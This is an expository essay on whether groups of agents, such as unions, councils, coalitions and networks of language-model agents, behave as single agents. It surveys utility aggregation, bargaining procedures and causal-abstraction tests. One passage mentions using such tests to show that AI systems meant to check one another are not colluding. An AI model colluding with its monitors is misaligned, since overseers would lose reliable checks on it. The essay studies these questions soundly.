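The group's utility for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

w(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

Here u₁ is the first member's utility, a₁ is its positive weight, and so on. The constant b does not affect any choice.

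Suppose one pay deal, X, is worth 10 to Ada and 0 to Ben. Another, Y, is worth 0 to Ada and 10 to Ben, and a third, Z, is worth 5 to each. Ada is indifferent between Z and a coin toss between X and Y, because the toss is also worth 5 to her on average. Ben is indifferent too, so the union must be as well. Since the union is a maximiser, it values the toss at the midpoint between its utilities for X and Y, so its utility for Z must be that midpoint. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) builds a full proof on this step, and notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later writers repaired.

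The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling all of Ada's utilities describes the same preferences, so her weight means nothing until somebody decides how to compare her gains with Ben's. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a group that comes close to respecting unanimous preferences still has a utility function close to a weighted sum, so the union gains little freedom by departing slightly from them.

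So the union can't prefer Z to the coin toss on the grounds that Z gives everyone something. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces the debate about this kind of fairness to the economist Peter Diamond's work in 1967.

### Alice, Bob and the cake

In 2025 Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argued that weighted sums are too inflexible for real coalitions. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake linearly, which means that the tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. They want to merge into a single maximiser. Say there are ten cakes, Alice gets x of them, her weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4. The merged agent's utility is

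0.6x + 0.4(10 − x) = 4 + 0.2x,

which is highest when Alice gets all ten. If Bob has the larger weight, he gets all ten. If their weights are equal, the sum is the same however they divide the cakes, so the agent doesn't care who gets them, and the smallest bribe could persuade it to give Alice everything.

Tossing a coin for the cakes would give both of them a chance. But the expected utility of the toss is halfway between the utilities of its two outcomes, so it can't be higher than both. A maximiser can therefore never strictly prefer the toss to both outcomes. With equal weights, the maximiser would be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Bob all the cakes.

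Some of Ngo's readers thought he hadn't taken linear preferences seriously enough. Suppose the budget buys ten cakes for whichever of two people is cheaper to supply that week, but only eight for the other, and each is the cheaper one half the time. If they split the money evenly, each averages 4.5 cakes a week. If all of it goes to the cheaper one, each averages 5. Two people who valued cake linearly would both agree in advance to the second arrangement, even though each week one of them gets no cake. If they would rather be sure of some cake, their utilities aren't linear, and maximising a weighted sum of those utilities will usually divide the cake between them.

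A more general reply uses the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Merging on any other terms would be foolish. Since Alice and Bob can use lotteries, the pairs of expected utilities open to them form a shape with no dents, so every point on its frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. An outsider can therefore describe any sensible merger as maximising such a sum. Where the frontier curves, the weights can single out one deal. In the cake example the frontier is a straight line, and the members may need a coin toss to decide which maximiser to become.

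The mathematics of this reply is right, but equal weights fit giving Bob nothing just as well as they fit an even split of the cakes. So they don't explain why Alice and Bob chose the even split or why either would stick to it.

Ngo's own answer is that these deals work only under very idealised bargaining. He gives three reasons:

- **They reward lying.** Alice can find out Bob's utilities only by asking him. Ngo expects each of them to exaggerate how hard they are to supply with cake, presumably to win a larger weight. Once they have agreed to feed whoever is cheaper, it pays to lie in the other direction.
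- **They tempt the loser to leave.** When Bob realises that he won't get any more cake, he has no reason to keep contributing to the budget. (Game theorists study which deals no part of a coalition would want to leave under the name of the core.)
- **They shift when an outsider changes its terms.** One of Alice's allies might offer the coalition cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them. The merged agent would then spend Bob's money on pies for Alice.

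One critic objected that Ngo was confusing the outcome of a merger with the mechanism that produces it. Under ideal conditions, a market reaches the Pareto frontier without anybody collecting reports of people's utilities. On this view, lying and desertion are frictions, and the more friction a coalition has, the less it resembles a single agent. That fits the idea that agency comes in degrees, but it also means that real coalitions may be some way from being maximisers.

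### Giving up the independence axiom

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant draws the more radical conclusion that a rational group needn't maximise expected utility at all. The standard argument for expected utility uses four axioms about preferences: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. *On The Independence Axiom* calls the first three relatively uncontroversial and says that most of the structure of expected utility comes from independence. According to this axiom, mixing the same chance of C into both A and B shouldn't change which is better. An agent that prefers B to A must therefore also prefer "C with probability p, otherwise B" to "C with probability p, otherwise A".

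Garrabrant's example is a married couple choosing a city. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston, and his preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. But he also has an 80 per cent chance of getting a job in California, which he would love and she likes about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the plan as a whole already favours him so much. The chance of moving to California has reversed their ranking of Atlanta and Boston, which violates the independence axiom.

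The usual warning is that a trickster could exploit such a couple by waiting until the job falls through and then charging them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay, because they still care about the bargain they made when California was possible.

Garrabrant combines the members' expected utilities with a geometric average instead of a weighted sum. When the members count equally, this ranks options the same way as multiplying their expected utilities. In the cake example, a coin toss gives Alice and Bob five cakes each on average, so the product is 5 × 5 = 25. Giving all the cakes to one of them yields 10 × 0 = 0. An agent that ranks options by this product therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to either of its results, which Harsanyi's group can never do.

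Critics answered that the couple would do better to move to Boston and compensate her, but Garrabrant had deliberately picked a decision too big for easy compensation. Another suggestion was to include the lost job in the description of the outcome, so that "Atlanta after a fair chance at California" differs from "Atlanta". This preserves the independence axiom. But if each spouse cares only about where they end up living, the couple's utility function can't be a fixed weighted sum of the spouses' utilities, because such a sum would rank Atlanta and Boston the same way whatever happened before.

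A group may also avoid exploitation without having a utility function. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* considers a market in which Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. An agent that won't give up a mushroom for a pepper should be willing to give up a pepper for two mushrooms, since making both trades would leave it a mushroom ahead. Some markets refuse both trades, even though nobody can drain them of resources. The same could happen in the union if Ada and Ben can each veto a change to the contract. If Ada blocks one swap of holidays for pay and Ben blocks another in the opposite direction, the union passes up a gain, but the hospital still can't exploit it.

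### Bargaining over how to decide

Ngo proposes that members bargain over a procedure for making decisions, because they can't foresee every situation and agree in advance on what to do. A procedure can cover unforeseen situations, provided the members keep following it. He therefore wants procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following them honestly. He calls agents built this way coalitional.

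His simplest example is cut-and-choose, in which Bob cuts a cake and Alice picks a piece. If Bob cuts it into two pieces he values equally, he is guaranteed half the cake by his own valuation. He doesn't need to know what Alice likes, and she doesn't need to trust him. But Bob can still exploit the procedure if he knows that Alice will choose whichever piece has more icing, by putting all the icing on a small piece and keeping the rest of the cake.

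Ngo's account of a larger agent begins with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make certain predictions come true. When parts of such a system disagree, the standard method is to average their predictions, weighted by confidence. A part that cares about its influence could then gain more of it by anticipating the others than by reporting what it thinks. Ngo suggests a different procedure for each kind of disagreement.

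For beliefs, he suggests a prediction market. Members buy shares in claims they consider underpriced and sell shares in claims they consider overpriced, and each share pays 1 if its claim is true. The market lets members specialise and pays them to remove contradictions. In the union's dilemma, two of the three negotiators think the hospital can afford six per cent (p), two think the nurses would strike (q), and only one thinks both. Prices of 0.67 for p, 0.67 for q and 0.33 for "p and q" would be consistent. If "p and q" fell to 0.20, a trader could sell one share in p and one in q and buy one in "p and q". That would bring in 1.14, and the trader would never have to pay out more than a net 1. Traders seeking this profit would push the prices back into line. The union would still have to turn its prices into a yes or no before it could act, and if the nurses never get the chance to strike,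 it may never learn whether they would have.

Ngo suggests an auction for plans, because a trader can profit from predicting a single step, but somebody who wants a plan to succeed has to coordinate every step. Members bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it earns. This should discourage exaggeration, because a member who bids more than the plan is worth loses money. One reader pointed out that somebody might overbid to mislead the others and recover the loss later. Ngo takes the auction from a model of bidders with limited computing power. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the podcast host Filan observes that a key part of that model is an allowance for every bidder, so that a long run of bad luck doesn't shut anyone out for good.

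No facts could later prove a trader right about values, so Ngo turns to voting. Under random-ballot voting, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. This also encourages compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a third option at 0.9. A random ballot between the favourites is worth 0.5 to each of them, so each does better if both vote for the third option. Ngo admits that members who bargain like this have a reason to start from extreme positions and demand concessions for giving them up.

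Much of this is conjecture, although cut-and-choose and random ballots are well understood, and formal models exist for markets and auctions of these kinds. Ngo calls the auction part a hunch. His main hypothesis is that maximisers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this whole set of procedures. Market prices would then serve as the coalition's beliefs, and its votes as its goals. The best support he offers is Andrew Critch's work on maximisers who disagree about the future. In Critch's framework, they should bet their influence on their predictions, so that members who turn out to be right gain power. This supports the market more than the auction or the vote. It also allows members to assign different probabilities, whereas Harsanyi's theorem gives everyone the same ones.

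Critics of the idea that interesting agents are coalitions have pointed out that chess programs can plan well without containing any smaller agents. One critic compares a successful coalition to a Portuguese man o' war, a colony of specialised organisms that looks and behaves like a single jellyfish. On this view, members that cooperate closely become parts of an ordinary maximiser. The same critic thinks that members who bargain as Garrabrant describes might pick a leader at random. Ngo answers that choosing a leader at random would leave them far from the Pareto frontier, but agrees that the theory needs much more mathematics.

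### Coalitions of probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) develop some of that mathematics in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so the agent favours the outcomes it expects. To combine several agents, they follow Harsanyi in taking a weighted sum of these utilities, then turn the result back into a distribution. This is called logarithmic pooling. Linear pooling averages the probabilities instead.

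Suppose the hospital and the union can ask the council for more pay, a new ward, or a larger grant that would cover the pay and the ward. The two organisations mostly favour the grant, but the union's second choice is pay and the hospital's is the ward. The table shows the union's distribution and the results of the two ways of combining it with the hospital's at equal weights. The last column shows the union's average utility under each.

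| | Grant | Pay | Ward | Value to the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The union alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |
| Linear pooling | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |

The hospital's numbers mirror the union's, so both gain from logarithmic pooling, which moves probability toward the request they agree on, and both lose from linear pooling. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit one member without harming another. They also prove that logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone only if there are at least three possible outcomes, and that for some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets everyone gain. Linear pooling amounts to picking one member at random to decide for everyone, so by this measure a random ballot can't make everyone better off unless the members first negotiate a compromise.

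This way of measuring welfare suits neural networks, since developers train them to give high probability to the text they see. It suits a union less well, because a union that is almost certain of a pay cut would, on this definition, want one.

### What a theory of agents made of agents would need

In 2024 Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, set out what a good mathematical theory of agents composed of agents should provide. Kulveit leads a research group in Prague that studies systems of people and AIs, and compares the present state of the subject to the study of conflict before game theory. He has three requirements:

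- **The same kind of object at every level.** If the members are agents but the result of their vote is a contract, nobody can apply the theory again to a group of such groups.
- **Room for conflict between levels.** The theory should be able to describe a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.
- **Beliefs and goals.** Levels should be able to believe different things and have goals about one another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

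In a conversation with Filan, Kulveit uses a cult as an example of conflict between a group and its members. The members have lost some of their agency to the cult, but they approve of what they are doing, and their utilities now closely match the cult's. We can't detect the problem with Harsanyi's theorem, because the cult respects every unanimous preference and could easily be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In a happy family, by contrast, belonging makes the members better able to get what they want.

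Kulveit thinks existing theories cover only parts of this. Social choice theory explains how members' preferences produce a collective result, but not how the collective then influences its members. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment, represent choices but not goals. In markets, influence runs both ways, since traders set prices and prices change what traders do. But people affect each other in many more ways than by bidding, and a few private deals outside a market can change how it behaves.

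Lee and colleagues' model meets the first requirement, because it represents both members and coalitions as distributions, and it partly meets the second. An agent can gain by joining a coalition while one of the smaller agents that make it up loses. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen even when splitting the agent into its parts leaves the coalition's overall distribution unchanged. So the union can benefit from an alliance that harms its retired nurses. But the model describes a single moment. Lee and colleagues work out the effect of slightly shifting the members' weights, but not of gradually changing what the members want, as the cult did.

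Kulveit had no finished theory in 2024, though he hoped to build one from active inference. In reply, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a toy model of when a set of agents has a joint intent. Others doubted that it is useful to describe people or AI systems as collections of agents. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which takes a biological approach, accepts that cities and institutions can remember and plan, but holds that this isn't enough to make them agents. One would also have to show that the institution maintains itself as a closed system at its own scale. This is much the same test that was hard to apply when the hospital and the union shared Ada's shifts.

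### A part with two wholes

Both Ngo and Kulveit mostly describe agents inside agents. In a comment on Kulveit's post, Ngo says he prefers the word "coalitional" because coalitions typically divide into smaller ones, as western civilisation divides into countries and countries into provinces. This structure is a tree, in which each part belongs directly to one whole. Marvin Minsky had already warned about trees in *The Society of Mind*, his 1986 book about minds as societies of simple agents. In the section *Heterarchies*, he writes that a tree is easy to build and understand because each agent takes instructions from one supervisor, but that it fails when two agents need each other's skills and neither can supervise the other.

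One of Ngo's readers suggested that subagents might cooperate because they reuse the same parts, not because they vote or trade. For example, one subagent might consist of C, D and E, and another of C, E and F. Ngo agreed that subagents share many facts and experiences, and thought that voting and bargaining might help to determine which shared parts they use. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) treats agents' bodies and their environment as one lower-level system that many agents share. In this model, each agent has its own dynamics at a higher level and controls what happens at the lower level. This allows one part to belong to two wholes, so it matters a great deal what happens when they steer it in different directions.

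Suppose Ada has to decide whether to tell Ben about the closed session. The union and the council can't both be single maximisers that control everything their members do, because the union would have her tell him and the council would have her keep quiet. In a tree, any two groups that share a member are nested, so the larger one could in principle decide for everyone in both. But neither the union nor the council contains the other. If Ada decides and each group only influences her, then neither group controls all of its members' choices, as a single maximiser would have to.

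Merging the groups creates a problem with the weights. Say the union consists of Ada and Ben, the council consists of Ada and a councillor called Omar, and each group adds up its members' utilities equally. If the merged group maximises expected utility and respects the groups' unanimous preferences, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. With positive weights α and β, this is

α(Ada + Ben) + β(Ada + Omar) = (α + β)Ada + αBen + βOmar,

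where each name stands for that person's utility. Ada counts for as much as Ben and Omar put together. If the three people's interests vary independently, no choice of α and β can count them equally. With no shared members, equal weights for the groups would have done so. The groups could fix this by giving Ada half a weight in each, but then the union would have to count her for less than Ben because of a job she holds somewhere else.

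Overlap also undermines the incentives that Ngo's procedures depend on. *Coalitional agency*, his earlier post about goals within a single mind, assumes that outside incentives affect members' bargaining positions without dominating what the agent does. That assumption can easily fail when members belong to other groups. His example of the ally with cheap pies becomes ordinary here, because the council is an ally of one of the union's negotiators.

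Suppose the union runs a prediction market on whether the hospital can afford six per cent. Ada knows about the cut to the grant, so she can make money by selling shares. Her sales lower the price, and from this the other negotiators learn roughly what she heard in the closed session. If she is loyal to the council, she may instead refuse to trade, or even buy shares at a loss to keep the price up. In an auction of plans, the council could promise her a reward for carrying out a cheap pay deal, and she could then outbid Ben for a plan that is worth less to the union. Whether a procedure is incentive-compatible therefore depends on everything its members stand to gain or lose, including what outsiders offer them. The union could try to offer Ada more for being honest than the council offers her, but it would first have to find out what the council was offering.

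## Testing whether a set of agents behaves as one

The union can choose a procedure for making decisions, but it may not then behave like a single agent. An outside observer has to work out whether it does from what its members do. A good test should also work for the union and the council at the same time, even though Ada belongs to both. One simple test can be applied to any set of agents, overlapping or not. A more developed test, which uses causal models, can't represent two groups that share a decision.

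### Three people with coins

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a toy model in reply to Kulveit's call for a theory of agents made of agents. It starts with a single decision, in which the decision-maker has several options, the world may be in one of several states, and the option and the state together determine the probability of each outcome. An observer can ascribe intent to the chosen option if some utility function and some belief about the world would together make it better, on average, than every other option. It must be better and not just tied for best, because otherwise a utility function that valued all outcomes equally would let the observer ascribe intent to any choice. The belief can be false, and it can include the idea that the world will react to the choice.

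To test several agents together, the observer treats their combined choices as one decision and everybody else's choices as part of the world. Suppose Ada and Ben each have a coin, which they can place heads up, place tails up, or toss. The outcome is how the two coins end up. Ada and Ben both toss. Ada's choice passes the test on its own, because she might want the coins to match and believe that Ben will choose the opposite side whenever she chooses one, so tossing is her only chance of a match. Ben's choice passes for the same reason.

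The pair fails the test because no utility function makes tossing both coins the single best option. Once the decision includes both coins, nobody is left to react to it, so a toss can't be worth more than the best of its possible results, as with Harsanyi's group. Ada and Ben could get that result for certain by putting the coins down that way up. If they had both chosen heads, the pair would have passed, because they might have wanted two heads.

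The example now includes Omar, the councillor. The union is again just Ada and Ben, and the council is Ada and Omar. Ada and Ben choose heads, and Omar tosses his coin.

| Set | A goal that fits | A belief that fits | Value of what they did | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | Both their coins show heads | Anything about Omar | 1 | 1/2 |
| Ada and Omar | Ada's coin shows heads and Omar's matches Ben's | Ben will choose the opposite side if Omar chooses one, and heads if Omar tosses | 1/2 | 1/4 |
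| Ben and Omar | Ben's coin shows heads and Omar's matches Ada's | Ada will react to Omar in the same way | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | None | Nobody is left to react | | |

If Omar chooses heads or tails, he and Ada expect Ben to choose the opposite, so his coin and Ben's won't match and the pair gets 0, whatever Ada does. If Omar tosses, his coin matches Ben's half the time. The pair then gets 1/2 if Ada chooses heads, 1/4 if she tosses too, and 0 if she chooses tails. Their single best option is therefore for Ada to choose heads and Omar to toss. Ben in fact chose heads without reacting to anyone, but the test allows false beliefs.

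When the set includes all three people, the value of what they did is halfway between the values of two outcomes, three heads and two heads with Omar's tails. One of these outcomes is worth at least as much as the midpoint, and the three could have guaranteed it. The union and the council can therefore each have a collective intent, although they share Ada, while the three people together have none. Under the enactive test, by contrast, any two self-sustaining systems that share a process merge into a larger one.

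If a set passes the test for collective intent, so does any set inside it, because the observer can keep the same goal and suppose that the smaller set correctly expected what the others would do. This makes the test too easy to pass for it to pick out real groups. Ben and Omar pass, though they have no group in common. If the outcome records what everybody did, any collection of people who don't act at random passes, including strangers on a street, since an observer can always suppose that they wanted exactly what happened. Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic. To distinguish the union from the strangers, an observer would also need to know what each would have done in other circumstances.

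### From a detailed model to a simpler one

Causal models are designed to answer such questions. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. To intervene is to set a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its equation, and see what changes. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes an election with 99 voters and a campaign that can run two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every voter. The voters fall into three groups of 33 (for example, older wealthy voters, soccer moms and young singles), and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. A simpler model can therefore have one variable for each group's total vote.

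The simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if changing the advertising in the detailed model and then adding up the votes gives the same totals as changing the advertising in the simpler model. This test works only for some interventions. If somebody forces the third voter to vote yes, it isn't clear what to change in the simpler model, which has no third voter. In this example, Beckers and Halpern therefore allow interventions only on the advertising.

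In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond extend this to models that contain agents. They give every ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which is the rule that produces its values. For the union's pay demand, the mechanism variable is the union's strategy for choosing demands. A mechanism variable is an agent, relative to a given utility function, if it responds rationally to the other mechanisms. In the standard case, this means that its rule maximises expected utility whatever the other mechanisms are. If the hospital starts hiring replacements during strikes, the union's strategy has to become the best one against that policy.

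Anything is an agent under this definition, because any rule is best for a utility function that values every outcome equally. So Jørgensen and colleagues define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose rule also changes in response to at least one change elsewhere. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on and off as the temperature changes, but its rule is always to turn the heater on when the room is cold. It would still do so if an electrician rewired the heater to cool the room. This thermostat is therefore at best a trivial agent, although Dennett was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats.

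A group is then a collective agent if there is a valid simpler model in which a single agent makes the group's decisions. Two translations connect the models. One, τ, turns the detailed outcomes into simpler ones, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the detailed mechanisms into interventions on the simpler ones. For every intervention y that ω covers, the models have to satisfy

τ(outcomes of the detailed model after y) = outcomes of the simpler model after ω(y),

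where both sides are probability distributions. The abstraction is *strong* if, in addition, every way of setting the simpler mechanisms corresponds to something one could do in the detailed model. Nothing here depends on what the members think, so this is a mathematical form of interpretivism, on which a group has goals if ascribing them predicts its outward behaviour.

Wanting the same thing doesn't make people a collective agent by this standard. Suppose Ada and Ben each decide whether to back a strike or a ban on overtime. Each gets 2 if both back the strike, 1 if both back the ban, and nothing if they split. When each expects the other to back the ban, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may get stuck with it. A single agent deciding for both would always choose the strike, so a model that treats them as one agent isn't a valid abstraction. In Kosoy's model, an observer could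 explain the ban by supposing that they preferred it. Jørgensen and colleagues rule this out by requiring the single-agent model to stay correct when somebody changes the payoffs. They also show that a pair like this does become a collective agent if each person chooses assuming that the other will adapt.

### A goal that neither part has

An actor-critic system is a common kind of learning program with two parts. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's goal is to take the action with the highest prediction. Neither has the goal of getting reward, but the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

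Suppose the system controls a cleaning robot that gets a reward when it finds dirt. Turning right takes it to the kitchen 90 per cent of the time and otherwise to the hall, while turning left takes it to the kitchen only 20 per cent of the time. It finds dirt on 60 per cent of visits to the kitchen and 10 per cent of visits to the hall. An accurate critic predicts 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 for turning right and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20 for turning left, so the actor turns right. If the rates of finding dirt in the two rooms are swapped, the predictions change to 0.15 for right and 0.50 for left, and the actor turns left. A single agent that wanted reward would make the same choice as the system in each case.

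A standard way of reading incentives off a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to influence which room the robot ends up in, yet the robot steers toward the dirty one. Earlier work had suggested describing the system as one agent but had not justified doing so. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the single-agent model is a strong abstraction of the two-part one and that its agent maximises reward, so the incentive belongs to the system as a whole.

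The single-agent model has no variable for the critic. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls such omitted variables "forgotten". The model therefore can't predict what the robot will do if somebody tampers with the critic. It also assumes that the critic's predictions are already accurate, because the framework describes agents that have settled into responding well to one another, not how they got there. During training, when the predictions are still poor, the system may not behave like a reward maximiser.

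Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, for a supposed agent whose parts all follow rules that never change, whatever happens to the rest of the system. In any strong abstraction that preserves every distinction in what the supposed agent responds to, it is at most a trivial agent. For example, describing a building full of thermostats as an agent doesn't make it one.

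The condition about preserving distinctions is necessary. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the room is below 20 degrees, but the simpler model records any temperature below 22 as "cold". In winter "cold" usually means 5 degrees and the heating is on, while in spring it usually means 21 and the heating is off. In the simpler model, the thermostat's response to cold changes with the season, even though its actual rule stays the same.

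Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help show that AI systems meant to check one another aren't working together. The proposition is of little use for Ada's town, where people change their strategies all the time. It rules out some collective agents, but gives no conditions under which a set of adaptable members will become a collective agent.

### Countries that choose how much to pollute

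Few real groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how close some simulated groups come. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If a country pollutes q and the world as a whole pollutes Q, a citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where a, b and d differ from person to person. Pollution at home brings benefits up to a point, and everybody suffers from the world's total. The researchers then intervene on the citizens' preferences by lowering a by various amounts, as a tax or an advertising campaign might.

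In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens play a game that results in an equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own vote. In the simpler model, the players are the five countries, whose utility functions all have the form Aq − Bq² − DQ². A neural network learns from 1,000 sample interventions how a change in the citizens' preferences should change those of the countries. The researchers test its predictions of pollution on another 500 interventions and compare them with a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention.

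They try three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, citizens report their utility functions, the country picks the level with the highest total utility, and payments give citizens a reason to report honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

| Voting rule | Average error with countries as agents | Average error of the baseline | Difference |
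|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is the least surprising. The sum of citizens' utilities is a function of the same form as each citizen's, so a country that maximises the sum is a single maximiser by construction. The remaining error comes from the neural network's imperfect learning. Median voting is more informative because a country's middle vote behaves almost like the choice of an agent with this kind of utility function, even though nothing guarantees that it will.

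The failure under the random dictator rule is harder to interpret. Every dictator is a maximiser, but a different one may decide each time, and no single set of national preferences fits them all. Even the baseline's error is almost four times as large as under the other rules, because the random choice of dictator moves pollution up and down with or without an intervention. So the simulation doesn't distinguish a country with no stable goals from one whose choices are very noisy.

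Jørgensen and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept and put simplicity ahead of realism. The citizens' utility functions have the same shape as the countries', which must make it easier for a country to behave as one agent. The five countries also share no members.

### One decision in two groups

Dual citizens would raise a problem for the framework itself, not only for the simulation. The framework matches each variable in the simpler model with a set of variables in the detailed one, and these sets must be disjoint, so two different collective decisions can't include the same person's decision. If Ada's choice about whether to tell Ben about the closed session is part of what the union does, it can't also be part of what another agent in the same simpler model does, and the council is left with only Omar's choices.

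An example shows why this requirement is needed. If Ada, Ben and Omar each have two options, there are eight combinations of choices. The union's decision consists of Ada's and Ben's choices, and the council's consists of Ada's and Omar's, so each decision has four possible values. A model with these two variables has sixteen combinations, and in half of them Ada both tells Ben and keeps quiet. An intervention in this model could make the union tell Ben and the council keep the secret, but nothing in the town corresponds to that intervention.

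Jørgensen and colleagues notice a related problem with goals. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, separate variables for their utilities would be linked by logic rather than cause and effect. They avoid this by treating utilities as functions of variables, such as the number of bicycles, but they have no similar method for decisions.

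Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction *constructive* if it sorts detailed variables into separate clusters, one for each simpler variable. They expect this kind to be the most useful in practice, but argue that weaker kinds without this requirement are interesting too. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) describe abstractions in which the simpler variables don't correspond to separate clusters. They are motivated by neural networks, where a concept often has no neurons of its own. In one of their examples, three concepts correspond to three directions in a two-dimensional space. The three can't all be set independently, because fixing any two determines a point in the space, and therefore the third. Their mathematics allows for this, but an intervention on several concepts is then no longer just a combination of interventions on each.

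Describing the union and the council in the same way would require a new definition of rational response. To check whether the union's strategy is the best one, we vary it while holding everyone else's strategies fixed. But if Ada's choice is part of both the union's strategy and the council's, we can't vary it while holding the council's strategy fixed.

A simpler solution is to use separate models for separate questions. In a model of the pay talks, Ada and Ben make up the union and Omar is an individual. In a model of the budget, Ada and Omar make up the council and Ben is an individual. Kosoy's test also works this way, since it examines one set at a time and treats everybody else as part of the world. However, we can't use either model to work out how the union as a whole would respond to a new strategy of the council as a whole.

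Even with two models, both groups can't do best when they need Ada to act differently in the same situation. If both models are exact, they have to agree about what Ada does, because both have to match the same detailed model. Suppose that, in just one of the situations they cover, the union would do best only if Ada told Ben, and the council only if she didn't. Whatever Ada does, at least one group then fails to respond rationally, so it isn't an agent in the exact sense. A modeller could accept some error, or restrict each model to certain interventions, which the framework permits. The union might then be an agent with respect to changes in the hospital's offers, and the council with respect to changes in tax revenue, with no claim about closed sessions.

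The other solution is to give each role its own decision variable. Variables in these models represent decisions rather than people, so Ada's demand at the bargaining table and her vote on the budget can be separate variables. If the union includes the first and the council includes the second, both groups fit into one model with no shared variables. This is the causal version of the idea that a group's behaviour includes only what its members do in their roles in that group.

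In the pollution model, suppose a citizen votes in two countries under the VCG rule and honestly reports to each one what she wants from it. Each country still adds up utility functions of the same form, so both are still exact maximisers. But a tax that changes her preferences may now affect both countries' goals at once. The payments that reward honesty within one country also don't reflect what she could gain in the other, so she may have a reason to misreport.

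In the town, one would need a variable for Ada's loyalties that influences both of her roles and belongs to neither group. If the hospital offers her a promotion, this variable changes, which may change both her demands and her votes. Predicting the union then requires knowing something about Ada that isn't part of the union, so the union is no longer self-contained. A single act that belongs to both roles can't be split between them. Ada either tells Ben or doesn't, so a model with one variable for what she tells him as a negotiator and another for what she tells him as a councillor would again allow impossible combinations.

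### Groups of language models

Groups of AI agents are much easier to experiment on than unions, because researchers can put the same model in the same situation hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. Each of the following experiments measures something relevant to whether a group acts as a unit, though none applies Jørgensen and colleagues' test.

A large number of agents doesn't necessarily behave as one. MoltBook is a social media site where more than two million AI agents post and comment. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) added their own agents, which looked like ordinary users but posted test questions. Some questions were very hard problems, some required combining information from several contributors, and some only required counting in sequence. The site did worse on the hard problems than a single leading model. Most posts got no replies, even when the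 task was trivial. When agents did respond to the posts that required combining information, they often combined it correctly. Li and colleagues compare the site to a bulletin board, and a set of agents has little chance of acting as one if they don't read one another's messages.

Agents can respond to one another without forming a group agent. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, built networks of 1,000 language-model agents using the small open model Mistral 7B. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. The post could stop spreading early or reach most of the network, depending on the network, the post itself and how many agents shared it at the start.

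Baumann and Starnini could predict these cascades from the behaviour of one agent. They presented a single agent with each situation 200 times and recorded how often it shared the post. The prediction worked only if it included the number of accounts the agent followed as well as the proportion of them that had shared the post. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

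A sceptic about group agency has this sort of case in mind, and List would have no reason to ascribe goals to the network either. Jørgensen and colleagues' proposition implies that no set of these agents can be a non-trivial agent in a strong abstraction that keeps track of everything they see, because the agents have no memory and their rule for sharing stays the same whatever rules the others follow. Every agent's circle of contacts shares members with many other circles, but this overlap causes no trouble because Baumann and Starnini never have to treat a circle as an agent.

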